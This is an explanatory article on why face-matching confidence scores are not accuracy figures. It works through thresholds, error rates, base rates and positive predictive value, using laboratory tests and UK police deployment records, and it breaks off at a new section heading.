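# Why a face-matching confidence score is not a measure of accuracy: base rates, calibration and testing on new populations

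## What a face-matching system measures and reports

Face recognition software compares images of faces and computes how alike they are. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police forces use it to identify strangers in CCTV stills. In each case the core output is a similarity score, one number for each pair of images. Vendors also call it a confidence score or a match score, and many report it on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A score of 92 describes how alike the software found the two images. It is easily misread as a 92 per cent chance that they show the same person.

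### From photograph to score

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, then crops and straightens it. It also shrinks the image to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too small to show skin pores or single hairs.

The feature extractor is a neural network, software that learns its calculations from examples. It turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the template. During training, developers give it many photographs with identity labels and adjust it until photographs of one person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) explains that many current methods treat each template as a point on a many-dimensional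 sphere and train the network to widen the angles between different people's templates. The same survey acknowledges that the resulting numbers are opaque. For example, nobody can identify which number represents the width of the nose.

The comparator then takes two templates and computes how close they are. Vendors mostly keep their method secret, but the usual options are a distance between the two points or the angle between them. The standard way to express the angle is cosine similarity:

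$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The system multiplies the two templates entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the templates' vector lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the templates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real templates commonly contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the probe image (the photograph of the unknown person) has the template (3, 4), and the reference database (the stored images) contains images of Ann, with template (4, 3), and Beth, with template (5, 0). As vectors, all three templates have length 5.

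- Probe and Ann: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Probe and Beth: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

The vendor wants to report scores on a scale from 0 to 100. One way is to add 1 to the original score, halve the result and multiply by 100, which gives Ann 98 and Beth 80. Another is to set negative scores to zero and multiply by 100, which gives Ann 96 and Beth 60. Ann ranks first either way, but Beth's score differs by 20 points between the two formulas, even though her photograph is the same. Neither formula uses any information about how often two images with a given score show the same person.

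Commercial scales differ far more than this. The National Academies list scores that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3, and 0.6 to 0.9, and no standard governs any of them. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US standards agency NIST, gives the scores of four algorithms on one pair of photographs of John Lennon. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 one from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562. This is higher than Paravision's score, but the match failed, because about one in 500 comparisons between different people score that high. An older algorithm from Cogent gave 2521, a score that 48 per cent of such comparisons reach.

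A low score can mean that the images show two different people, or that they show the same person but one image is out of focus.

In the last step, the system compares the score with a threshold and reports a match if the score is higher. The system's owner chooses the threshold, often on the vendor's advice. In *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to its own product, Amazon's cloud business AWS explains that the software returns a score from 0 to 100 and the customer decides what counts as a match. The guide's example thresholds are 95 for checking someone's identity and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos.

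### Verification, database searches and live watchlists

Verification is a one-to-one comparison. Someone claims an identity by trying to unlock a phone or presenting a passport, and the system compares their face with the image on file for that identity.

A search is one-to-many. The system compares a probe image with every template in a reference database, or uses a shortcut to the same end, and ranks the results. British police run retrospective searches, made after an event, using stills from CCTV, phones and social media. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, and police in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024. Some forces also let officers photograph a person in the street and search immediately from a mobile app.

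Criminal investigators usually run searches without a threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and a human reviewer compares them with the probe. Grother illustrates this with a list of eight candidates whose scores fall from 3.142 to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would return only the first. Without a threshold, the list is always full, whether or not the person is in the database, so a top rank means only that the system scored that face as more similar to the probe than the others.

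In live use, a camera films a public place, each passing face becomes a probe, and the reference database is a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The system needs a threshold because an alert sends officers towards someone. Police cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, and nearly all of those people were not on a watchlist.

Testers therefore split searches into two groups. A mated search is for someone who is in the database, and the system should return that person. A non-mated search is for someone who is not in the database, and the system should return nobody. The tester knows which kind each search is, but an officer running a real search usually doesn't. The base rate is the share of searches that are mated or, in live use, the share of passing people who are on the watchlist.

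### Counting the errors

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, evaluated the Cognitec software that the Police National Database uses. The laboratory, which is the country's measurement institute, placed reference images of 401 volunteers among roughly 180,000 police custody images. It ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the volunteer's reference image was among the images searched, and 3,914 non-mated searches, in which it was left out. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.80, with counts calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

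| Kind of search | Searches | Match reported | No match reported | Images compared per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mated | 3,513 | 3,478 (right person) | 35 | about 180,000 |
| Non-mated | 3,914 | 106 (wrong person) | 3,808 | about 180,000 |

Each of the standard rates is a fraction of something in this table, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath.

- **True positive identification rate (TPIR)**: the share of mated searches that return the right person. 3,478 / 3,513 = 99.0 per cent.
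- **False positive identification rate (FPIR)**: the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold. 106 / 3,914 = 2.7 per cent.
- **False match rate (FMR)**: the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. The non-mated searches involved about 3,914 × 180,000, or 705 million, comparisons. If each of the 106 bad searches returned one wrong image, the FMR was about 1 in 6.6 million. Some may have returned several, which would make it higher.
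- **Base rate**: the share of all searches that are mated. 3,513 / 7,427 = 47 per cent.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)**: the share of reported matches that are correct. 3,478 / (3,478 + 106) = 97.0 per cent.

A mated search can also return a wrong person, either alongside the right one or in their place, but the PPV in the table ignores this. Many published tests, including those from NIST, report the miss rate, called the false negative identification rate (FNIR), instead of TPIR. FNIR is 100 per cent minus TPIR.

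The FMR and the FPIR in this example count the same 106 errors. The FMR is 1 in 6.6 million comparisons and the FPIR is 1 in 37 searches, because each search makes 180,000 comparisons, any of which can produce a false match. If a vendor quotes the FMR for a product meant for searching, the number is true but of little direct use to the buyer.

The PPV needs the most caution because its 97 per cent depends on a base rate of 47 per cent, which came from the design of the test, not from police work. If the laboratory had run ten times as many non-mated searches with the software, threshold and scores unchanged, TPIR would still be 99.0 per cent and FPIR still 2.7 per cent. But there would be about 1,060 wrong matches alongside the same 3,478 right ones, and the PPV would drop to 77 per cent.

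### What "confidence" runs together

Amazon's documentation for programmers uses "confidence" in two senses. It defines the similarity value in a search result as "Confidence in the match of this face with the input face", and its *CompareFaces* documentation describes the threshold as a "minimum level of confidence in the face matches". The same response also contains a separate field named "confidence", which Amazon says concerns whether the box drawn on the photograph contains a face, so a high value in that field doesn't indicate whose face it is.

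Leaving face detection aside, a person reading "confidence: 92" could still be asking any of three different things.

The similarity score measures how alike two images are, on the vendor's own scale. The software computes it from the two images alone, and it can be compared only with other scores from the same version of that software.

For verification, the false match rate (FMR) and the share of genuine pairs that the system fails to match show how often it errs at a given threshold. For a search, the true-positive and false-positive identification rates (TPIR and FPIR) show this. These rates come from tests in which the testers already know who is in each picture, and they describe performance across the whole test rather than the reliability of any single match. AWS reports one such test of Rekognition, by the laboratory iBeta, on good-quality identity photographs. The test used a threshold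 of 95, which is a similarity score and not an accuracy rate. Across six demographic groups, the lowest rate of correctly matching genuine pairs was 99.97 per cent, and the highest false match rate was about one in 800,000 pairs.

An officer with an alert, or the person the officer has stopped, wants to know how likely the match is to be right. PPV measures this, and calculating it requires both the base rate and error rates from similar people and images. The software computes its score from two pictures, which don't show how many of the people walking past the camera are on the watchlist. But PPV is an average over every match the system reports, and a match far above the threshold is generally more likely to be right than one just above it. Estimating the probability that a match with a particular score is right requires a further procedure, calibration.

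In the enlarged version of the test above, the FPIR was 2.7 per cent, but 1,060 matches, nearly a quarter of the total, were wrong. The easiest mistake is to subtract the FPIR from 100 per cent and take the result, here 97.3 per cent, as the share of matches that are correct.

### Why one "accuracy" figure is not enough

Four percentages from the Cognitec test could each fairly be called its "accuracy": 99.0% of mated searches found the right person, 97.3% of non-mated searches correctly returned nobody, 97.0% of reported matches were correct, and 98.1% of all searches had the correct outcome. These figures are close because the test had about as many mated searches as non-mated ones, but they can differ widely in the field.

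Trade reporting often quotes one of these figures and omits the rest. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) took a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for NEC's software, at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, and concluded that the system correctly identified people "99.85 percent of the time". That is true only of people who were in the database. Nobody else had a correct match to find, so the relevant figure for them is the false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

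POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, a PPV of 99.5 per cent. The false positive rate was 0.0003 per cent, so the system was right about 99.9997 per cent of the people who weren't on the watchlist. The same briefing calls the threshold of 0.6 an "accuracy threshold", so three different numbers could be mistaken for the system's accuracy. The PPV and false positive rate are both good, but neither gives the TPIR, because nobody counted the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert.

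Overall accuracy would be misleading here. Ten false alerts at a rate of 0.0003 per cent imply roughly three million faces. Unless the system missed far more wanted people than it caught, at most a few thousand of those faces belonged to wanted people. A camera that was switched off would have missed all of them but raised no false alerts, so its overall accuracy would have been about 99.9 per cent.

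The National Academies conclude that there is no one-line answer to how good face recognition is. Grother's answer is that a face search will succeed 100 per cent of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. That answer also has caveats about twins, covered faces and demographic differences. A buyer can check most of these conditions in advance, but an investigator with an unknown face usually can't check whether the person is in the database. The base rate describes how often that condition is met.

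## Why a score of 0.8 does not mean 80 per cent

At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database reports only matches scoring 0.80 or more. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 97 per cent of the matches reported at this threshold were right, but only about a third of those scoring between 0.80 and 0.85 were. If the score were a probability, we would expect at least 80 per cent of both groups to be right.

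### The Cognitec test at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory needed faces whose identities it already knew, so it used 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Photographers took custody-style portraits of them, plus smartphone and digital-camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers added selfies. The rest of the reference database consisted of about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody images of some 116,000 people.

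In each of the 3,513 mated searches, the database held one portrait of every volunteer, and the probe image was one of the other photographs. For each non-mated search, the laboratory left out only the portrait of the person in the probe image. It also used the 401 portraits as probes in these searches, which brought their total to 3,914.

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, but only a threshold can keep strangers out of the non-mated searches. The software's results at five threshold settings are below, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

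| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Non-mated searches returning a wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 1,276 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 513 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 106 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 8 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than nine in ten of the false matches and lowers TPIR by less than one percentage point. Raising it again to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches, but the software then misses about 250 more people who were in the database.

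These were good photographs, with roughly 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook most of the blurred shots. The laboratory warns that the range of scores can change with image quality, so a threshold that suits these photographs may need adjusting for others. For the same reason, a score of 0.80 may not indicate the same degree of certainty for every set of photographs.

### How often a score of about 0.8 was right

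With a threshold of 0.80, the system reports every match that scores above it, and most correct matches in this test scored over 0.90. Those high-scoring matches are why 97 per cent of all reported matches were correct. The accuracy of matches scoring about 0.8 has to be calculated without them.

The table of thresholds can be used to estimate how many matches in a score band were right. When the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.85, TPIR falls by 1.6 percentage points, so the right person scored in that band in about 56 mated searches. FPIR falls by 2.5 points, so the highest-scoring stranger scored in that band in about 98 non-mated searches. Of these 154 matches, 56 were right, or 36 per cent. The same method works for the other bands.

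| Score | Right person | Wrong person | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 11 | 763 | 1% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 18 | 407 | 4% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 56 | 98 | 36% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 193 | 8 | 96% |
| 0.90 and over | 3,228 | 0 | 100% |

The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded, and they exclude any wrong people returned in mated searches. But rounding is far too small an effect to explain the pattern. Matches scoring in the high 0.70s were wrong about 24 times in 25, although a reader might take such a score to mean that a match is probably right. Matches scoring 0.1 higher were nearly always right.

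The 36 per cent figure for scores between 0.80 and 0.85 depends on the base rate, as the PPV does. With ten times as many non-mated searches, the same band would contain about 980 wrong matches and the same 56 right ones. About 5 per cent of the matches in it would then be right, although the software would display the same scores.

### The same software on a different scale

Suppose Cognitec decided to square every score before showing it. A pair that used to score 0.80 would now score 0.64, and a police force that wanted to keep its old setting would move its threshold from 0.80 to 0.64. Nothing else would change. The mathematical reason is that squaring positive numbers preserves their order. For any strictly increasing function *f*,

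$$s > t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(s) > f(t)$$

where *s* is a score and *t* the threshold. Every search that cleared the old threshold clears the new one, and every search that failed still fails. The candidates stay in the same order, the same people set off false matches, and so TPIR, FPIR and PPV are all exactly what they were.

Cognitec could just as easily stretch the scale the other way, for example by replacing each score *s* with 1 − (1 − *s*)². This table shows all three versions.

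| Original threshold | Squared | Stretched | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

A buyer who read the scores as probabilities would think the version that stretches 0.80 to 0.96 much more reliable than the one that squares it to 0.64, although both are the same software and make the same mistakes. At a given setting, the chance that a match is right has one value, so at most one of these three scores can equal it.

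A vendor could turn scores into probabilities by calibrating them. This means taking a large set of searches with known answers, working out how often matches at each score were right, and relabelling the scale with those rates. The resulting probabilities would hold for searches like the ones in the set. But a score isn't necessarily a probability just because it looks like one or because the software ranks faces well. The same ranking can be produced with many different sets of scores, as long as they put the faces in the same order.

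Rescaling also happens in practice, though harmlessly. UiPath, whose automation software can call Amazon's Rekognition, asks users for a number between 0 and 1, where Amazon uses 0 to 100. UiPath's instructions describe .8 as a "percentage of similarity" and, a few lines later, as a "confidence level".

### Other vendors' scales

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers, photographs and kinds of search to test the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office plans to use for a new national matching service. The right person always scored between 3981 and 18,922. In non-mated searches, where the person was not in the database, the best-scoring stranger scored between 1077 and 3051. Any threshold between the two ranges, such as 3500, therefore gave no errors of either kind.

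People may read Cognitec's 0.80 as 80 per cent only because it lies between 0 and 1. It serves the same purpose as a value of 3500 on a different scale, which nobody would mistake for a percentage.

No table can convert one vendor's scores exactly into another's. At a threshold of 2212, Idemia's algorithm had an FPIR of 2.0 per cent and a TPIR of 100 per cent. Cognitec's, at 0.80, wrongly matched more strangers, 2.7 per cent, and still missed 1 per cent of the people it should have found. If the two sets of scores were the same measurement on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, a threshold that wrongly matched fewer strangers could not also find more of the right people. The two algorithms rank pairs of faces in different orders, which converting the scores would not change. The National Physical Laboratory says in a footnote to its Cognitec table that thresholds for different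 algorithms "are not directly comparable".

The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. Both algorithms gave comparisons between the two scores in the range typical of two photographs of the same person. These scores weren't faulty, since the twins do look alike, and neither algorithm picked the wrong twin. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its non-mated results. Had it included them, the clean gap between Idemia's mated and non-mated scores would presumably have closed.

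The National Physical Laboratory tested live cameras using video of volunteers walking past police systems in London and Cardiff in 2022, usually ten times each. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers thresholds from 35 to 70. The next table compares one setting from each test, and I picked settings with similar false positive rates. All three tests used about 180,000 images from the same police collection.

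| Software | Images | Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | Still photographs | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| Idemia | Still photographs | 2212 | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Corsight | Live video | 40 | 95.4% | 2.9% |

Some police forces have run Corsight with the threshold set at 55. In the test, that setting produced seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks past the cameras, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.17 per cent, with a database much larger than any watchlist the police had used. It also missed about one in ten walks by people on the list. Neither error rate can be worked out from the threshold, and a score of 55 does not mean that a match has a 55 per cent chance of being correct.

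The effect of raising the threshold by a given amount also varies between products, and even within one product. On Corsight's scale, raising the threshold by 3.5 roughly halves the FPIR. On Cognitec's, raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 divides the FPIR by 2.5, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 divides it by about 13.

British police forces use different thresholds. According to Biometric Update, Essex Police has used 55 since August 2024, South Wales Police uses 0.64, and the Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, with 0.6 as its minimum. The South Wales and Metropolitan Police figures are for NEC software, which Computer Weekly explains scores similarity from 0 to 1. The Essex figure is on a different scale, so it doesn't show that Essex is less careful. On the NEC scale, even the small difference between 0.60 and 0.64 matters. Biometric Update reports that the laboratory's test of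 the software implied about one false alert in 6,000 faces at 0.60 and found none at 0.64.

### The ACLU, Amazon and 28 members of Congress

The best-known dispute over a face-matching threshold was between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, in July 2018. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the ACLU's test, which cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs into Amazon's Rekognition and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using the default settings. The software matched 28 members to photographs of other people.

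The default threshold was 80, which Suppe (2018) explained in *USA Today* as counting a match "at 80 percent certainty or more". If a score of 80 meant 80 per cent certainty, at least 22 of the 28 matches should have been correct, but none was.

Amazon offered this reading too, so it would be unfair to blame the press for it. In a statement printed in full in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company described the confidence threshold as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". It said that 80 per cent was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals but unsuitable for identifying people, and that it guides police customers to use a threshold of at least 95 per cent.

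A day later, in a blog post of 27 July, Amazon said it "continue[s]" to recommend a threshold of no less than 99 for law enforcement, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The ACLU (2018) answered with a timeline showing that in June 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for finding people in arrest photographs at a threshold of 85. It also pointed to a page on Amazon's website that showed 80 for "Face-Based User Verification", which is a way of identifying people. Recommending "at least 95" can just about be reconciled with recommending 99, but using 85 to search arrest photographs can't be reconciled with either.

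The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, a false positive rate of 5.2 per cent for this database at this setting. The result is sound, and a customer who kept the default setting could expect a similar rate with similar pictures. The ACLU also found that people of colour made up nearly 40 per cent of the false matches, compared with 20 per cent of Congress.

But every search was non-mated, assuming that no member's own arrest photograph was in the collection. Any match was therefore wrong, whatever the threshold, so the test can't be used to estimate what share of a police force's matches would be wrong. It also didn't measure how often Rekognition finds someone who is in the collection. It is as mistaken to say that the product is wrong 5 per cent of the time as to say that its matches are 80 per cent certain.

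Amazon's main objection was that the ACLU had chosen the wrong threshold. In Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST agreed that the threshold was inappropriate for this use. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because at least one police customer was using a looser setting. *About-Face*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that Amazon helped Washington County build a system that returned a ranked list of candidates however low their scores were.

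Grother said the threshold can be practically zero when there is one important search and several investigators to look through the results. His example was the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, where the suspect refused to give a name and officials searched the state's database. This advice makes sense if the threshold only controls how many faces people have to check, but not if it sets a minimum degree of certainty.

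Amazon also reran the experiment, comparing photographs of members of Congress with 850,000 faces at a threshold of 99, and found no misidentifications, according to GeekWire. The database was 34 times as large as the ACLU's, which created many more chances for a false match, so the result supports Amazon's claim that a higher threshold would have prevented most of the false matches.

Amazon could have found no false matches even if the true error rate was above zero. If it searched for all 535 members of Congress, an error rate of 1 in 180 would still produce no false matches about one time in twenty. At that rate, a police force making 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would get more than 50 false matches.

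More importantly, the published accounts of the rerun give no figure for missed matches. A threshold so high that no pair of photographs could reach it would also produce zero misidentifications. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Route Fifty that raising the setting to between 95 and 99 brings more false negatives, but nobody in the dispute measured how many. The ACLU didn't answer the magazine's question about whether it would retest at a higher threshold and count them. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, from January 2019, describes another test, which compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other images at a threshold of 99. It again reports zero false positives and nothing about misses.

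A match with a high confidence score can still be wrong. BuzzFeed News ran the FBI's most-wanted list through Amazon's celebrity recognition tool, which matched 17 people to celebrities, including the television painter Bob Ross, with "confidence" between 95 and 100 per cent. Amazon says this tool, which is separate from Rekognition's face search, is designed to allow more false positives and is unsuitable for police work. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that 95 per cent confidence on one Amazon product means something different from 95 per cent on another.

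### What Amazon's documentation says now

Amazon has dropped "percentage likelihood" from its technical descriptions, but it still describes the score as a likelihood elsewhere. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* calls the similarity score a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person". The next sentence explains a score of 95 per cent as "95% similarity", which is not the same as likelihood, so a careful reader could interpret the score either way. Soon afterwards, the page warns that even 99 per cent doesn't guarantee a match.

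Amazon's guide to face matching is clearer because it treats the score purely as a measure of similarity and reports accuracy separately, as rates that vary between datasets. The guide also says that Amazon has suspended police use of the face-comparison and face-search functions in criminal investigations, although the *Facts* page still recommends a threshold of 99 for law enforcement.

The default threshold for programmers is still 80. According to the AWS documentation for *CompareFaces*, the similarity score "indicates how closely the faces match", while the separate "confidence" field concerns face detection. But AWS's own Java example prints the similarity score followed by the words "% confidence". A developer who copied it would display a match "with 92% confidence", when 92 is neither the value of the confidence field nor the chance that the match is right.

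A buyer can avoid these problems by specifying error rates instead of scores. According to Route Fifty, the market research firm Forrester advised companies in 2018 to look for a false positive rate of no more than one in 50,000 and a false negative rate of no more than 5 per cent. The buyer also needs to establish what "one in 50,000" refers to. If it means comparisons, searching the ACLU's 25,000 arrest photographs would still produce one false match for every two searches on average. Finding the threshold that gives the chosen rates then requires a trial. AWS tells customers to collect a representative set of their own image pairs, label each as a match or a non-match, and try different thresholds until the results are acceptable.

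## Working out how likely a match is to be right

The chance that a reported match is right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the base rate as well as on the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

### From counts to a formula

Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches with the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.80, and the person is in the database in 1,000 of them. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, that threshold gave a TPIR of 99.0 per cent and an FPIR of 2.7 per cent. At those rates, the software finds the right person in 990 of those 1,000 searches. It also returns a stranger in 2.7 per cent of the other 9,000 searches, or 243. The force receives 1,233 matches and 990 are right, so the PPV is 80 per cent.

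The table repeats the sum for other base rates.

| Base rate | Mated searches | Right matches | Non-mated searches | Wrong matches | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 135 | 97% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,000 | 243 | 80% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 267 | 27% |

Dividing every count by the number of searches turns the method into a formula. If *b* is the base rate, right matches make up a share *b* × TPIR of all searches, and wrong matches a share (1 − *b*) × FPIR. So

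$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPIR}}{b \cdot \text{TPIR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{FPIR}}$$

For the bottom row, this is (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.027) = 0.0099 / 0.0366, or 27 per cent.

The formula also shows that a match is as likely to be wrong as right when *b* × TPIR equals (1 − *b*) × FPIR. For this software at this threshold, that happens at a base rate of about 2.7 per cent, or one search in 38. A force that expects a lower base rate should expect most of its matches to be wrong.

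At low base rates, finding more of the right people barely raises the PPV. With a base rate of 1 per cent, raising the TPIR from 99 to 100 per cent would leave the PPV at 27 per cent, while halving the FPIR would raise it to 43 per cent.

### Base-rate neglect

This point is much older than face recognition software. The American psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made it in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955). They criticised how their colleagues chose cut-off scores for psychological tests. One example was a questionnaire meant to identify army recruits who would be too disturbed to finish basic training. At its cut-off score, the questionnaire flagged 55 per cent of the men who failed and 19 per cent of the men who coped.

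Meehl and Rosen supposed that 5 per cent of 10,000 recruits would fail. The questionnaire would flag 275 of the 500 who were going to fail and 1,805 of the 9,500 who were not, so only 13 per cent of those flagged would actually fail. Overall, it would classify about 80 per cent of recruits correctly. Predicting that every recruit would cope, without using the questionnaire, would be correct for 95 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a face-matching threshold, which is also a cut-off score.

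Psychologists call leaving this figure out base-rate neglect. It is an easy mistake to make with face matching because nothing on an officer's screen shows the base rate. Percentages add to the problem, since 99.0 and 2.7 per cent don't show that non-mated searches may outnumber mated ones by a hundred to one. Counts such as 99 right matches and 267 wrong ones already take the sizes of the groups into account, so the reader only has to compare them.

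In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind, stated both as probabilities and as counts. People reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of the probability problems and 46 per cent of the count problems. Since they still got more than half of the count problems wrong, the table is worth writing out.

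### Ten wanted people in a crowd of 30,000

With live cameras, the base rate is far lower than in most database searches, so a useful FPIR has to be far lower too.

In the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test, the volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments. Each wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned each time the volunteer walked past the cameras, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. The laboratory asked them to walk normally and not look down at their phones. It then ran the video through the software twice, once with the volunteers' portraits on the watchlist and once without.

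The laboratory also estimated the FPIR for a watchlist of 18,000 images, which is closer to real use. The test used ten times as many images, so the laboratory divided the measured FPIR by ten. At a threshold of 55, the estimated FPIR is 1 in 5,700 and the TPIR is 89 per cent.

Suppose that 30,000 people walk past such a camera in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system should pick out about nine of the ten and raise false alerts on about 5.3 of the other 29,990 people. That makes roughly 14 alerts, and the PPV is about 63 per cent.

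If only one of the 30,000 is on the list each day, the system would find the wanted person on 89 of 100 days and raise about 526 false alerts over the same period. Only 14 per cent of its alerts would be right, although the software, cameras and threshold are the same as before.

The laboratory published results for other thresholds as well. This table applies them to the same crowd, again with a watchlist of 18,000.

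| Threshold | TPIR | Estimated FPIR | False alerts per 30,000 people | PPV with ten listed people | PPV with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 36 | 21% | 3% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 16 | 37% | 6% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 5.3 | 63% | 14% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 85% | 37% |

At a threshold of 63, the TPIR was 83 per cent and there were no false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. The estimates in the last two rows are rough because they are based on very few errors (seven at a threshold of 55 and two at 60).

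### What police forces have recorded

An early British deployment did far worse than any of these examples with ten listed people. At the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, South Wales Police's system flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of them were the wrong person, so the PPV was 7 per cent. Across 15 events, including the final, the force recorded 2,685 alerts, of which 234 were right. That leaves 215 alerts at the other 14 events, of which 61 were right. The PPV at those events was therefore 28 per cent, four times the figure for the final but still poor.

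Recent records are much better. In London, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were right. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces that year, that officers didn't stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, and that they spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition (LFR) that ended on 31 October 2026. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. In England, Essex Police use Corsight's software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports that 38 deployments produced 61 alerts, one of them wrong.

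| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Wrong share of alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, 2017 final | not given | 2,470 | 2,297 | not given | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

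A record like this depends on someone finding out whether each alert was right, and that isn't always possible. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for every deployment from January to mid-October, with separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed alerts. The rows add up to about 2,900 alerts, of which the force lists 17 as confirmed false and about 50 as true but unconfirmed. A few rows contain slips, so the totals are approximate. The PPV was 99.4 per cent if every unconfirmed alert was right, and about 98 per cent if every one was wrong. That difference is small, but it means the number of false alerts could be anywhere from 17 to about 67.

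Arrests are a poor measure of how many matches were correct. London's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, and many of the correct alerts in Western Australia were for registered sex offenders whom officers only wanted to speak to. Dividing arrests by alerts would make both systems look much less accurate than they were.

A short record can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called the technology "100 percent" accurate, with 61 alerts in three months and no false positives. A system whose alerts were right 95 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 23 chance of getting 61 in a row right. A Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead had no false alerts either, but Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports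 only about 7,500 faces and two interventions, which is too little data to estimate a PPV.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

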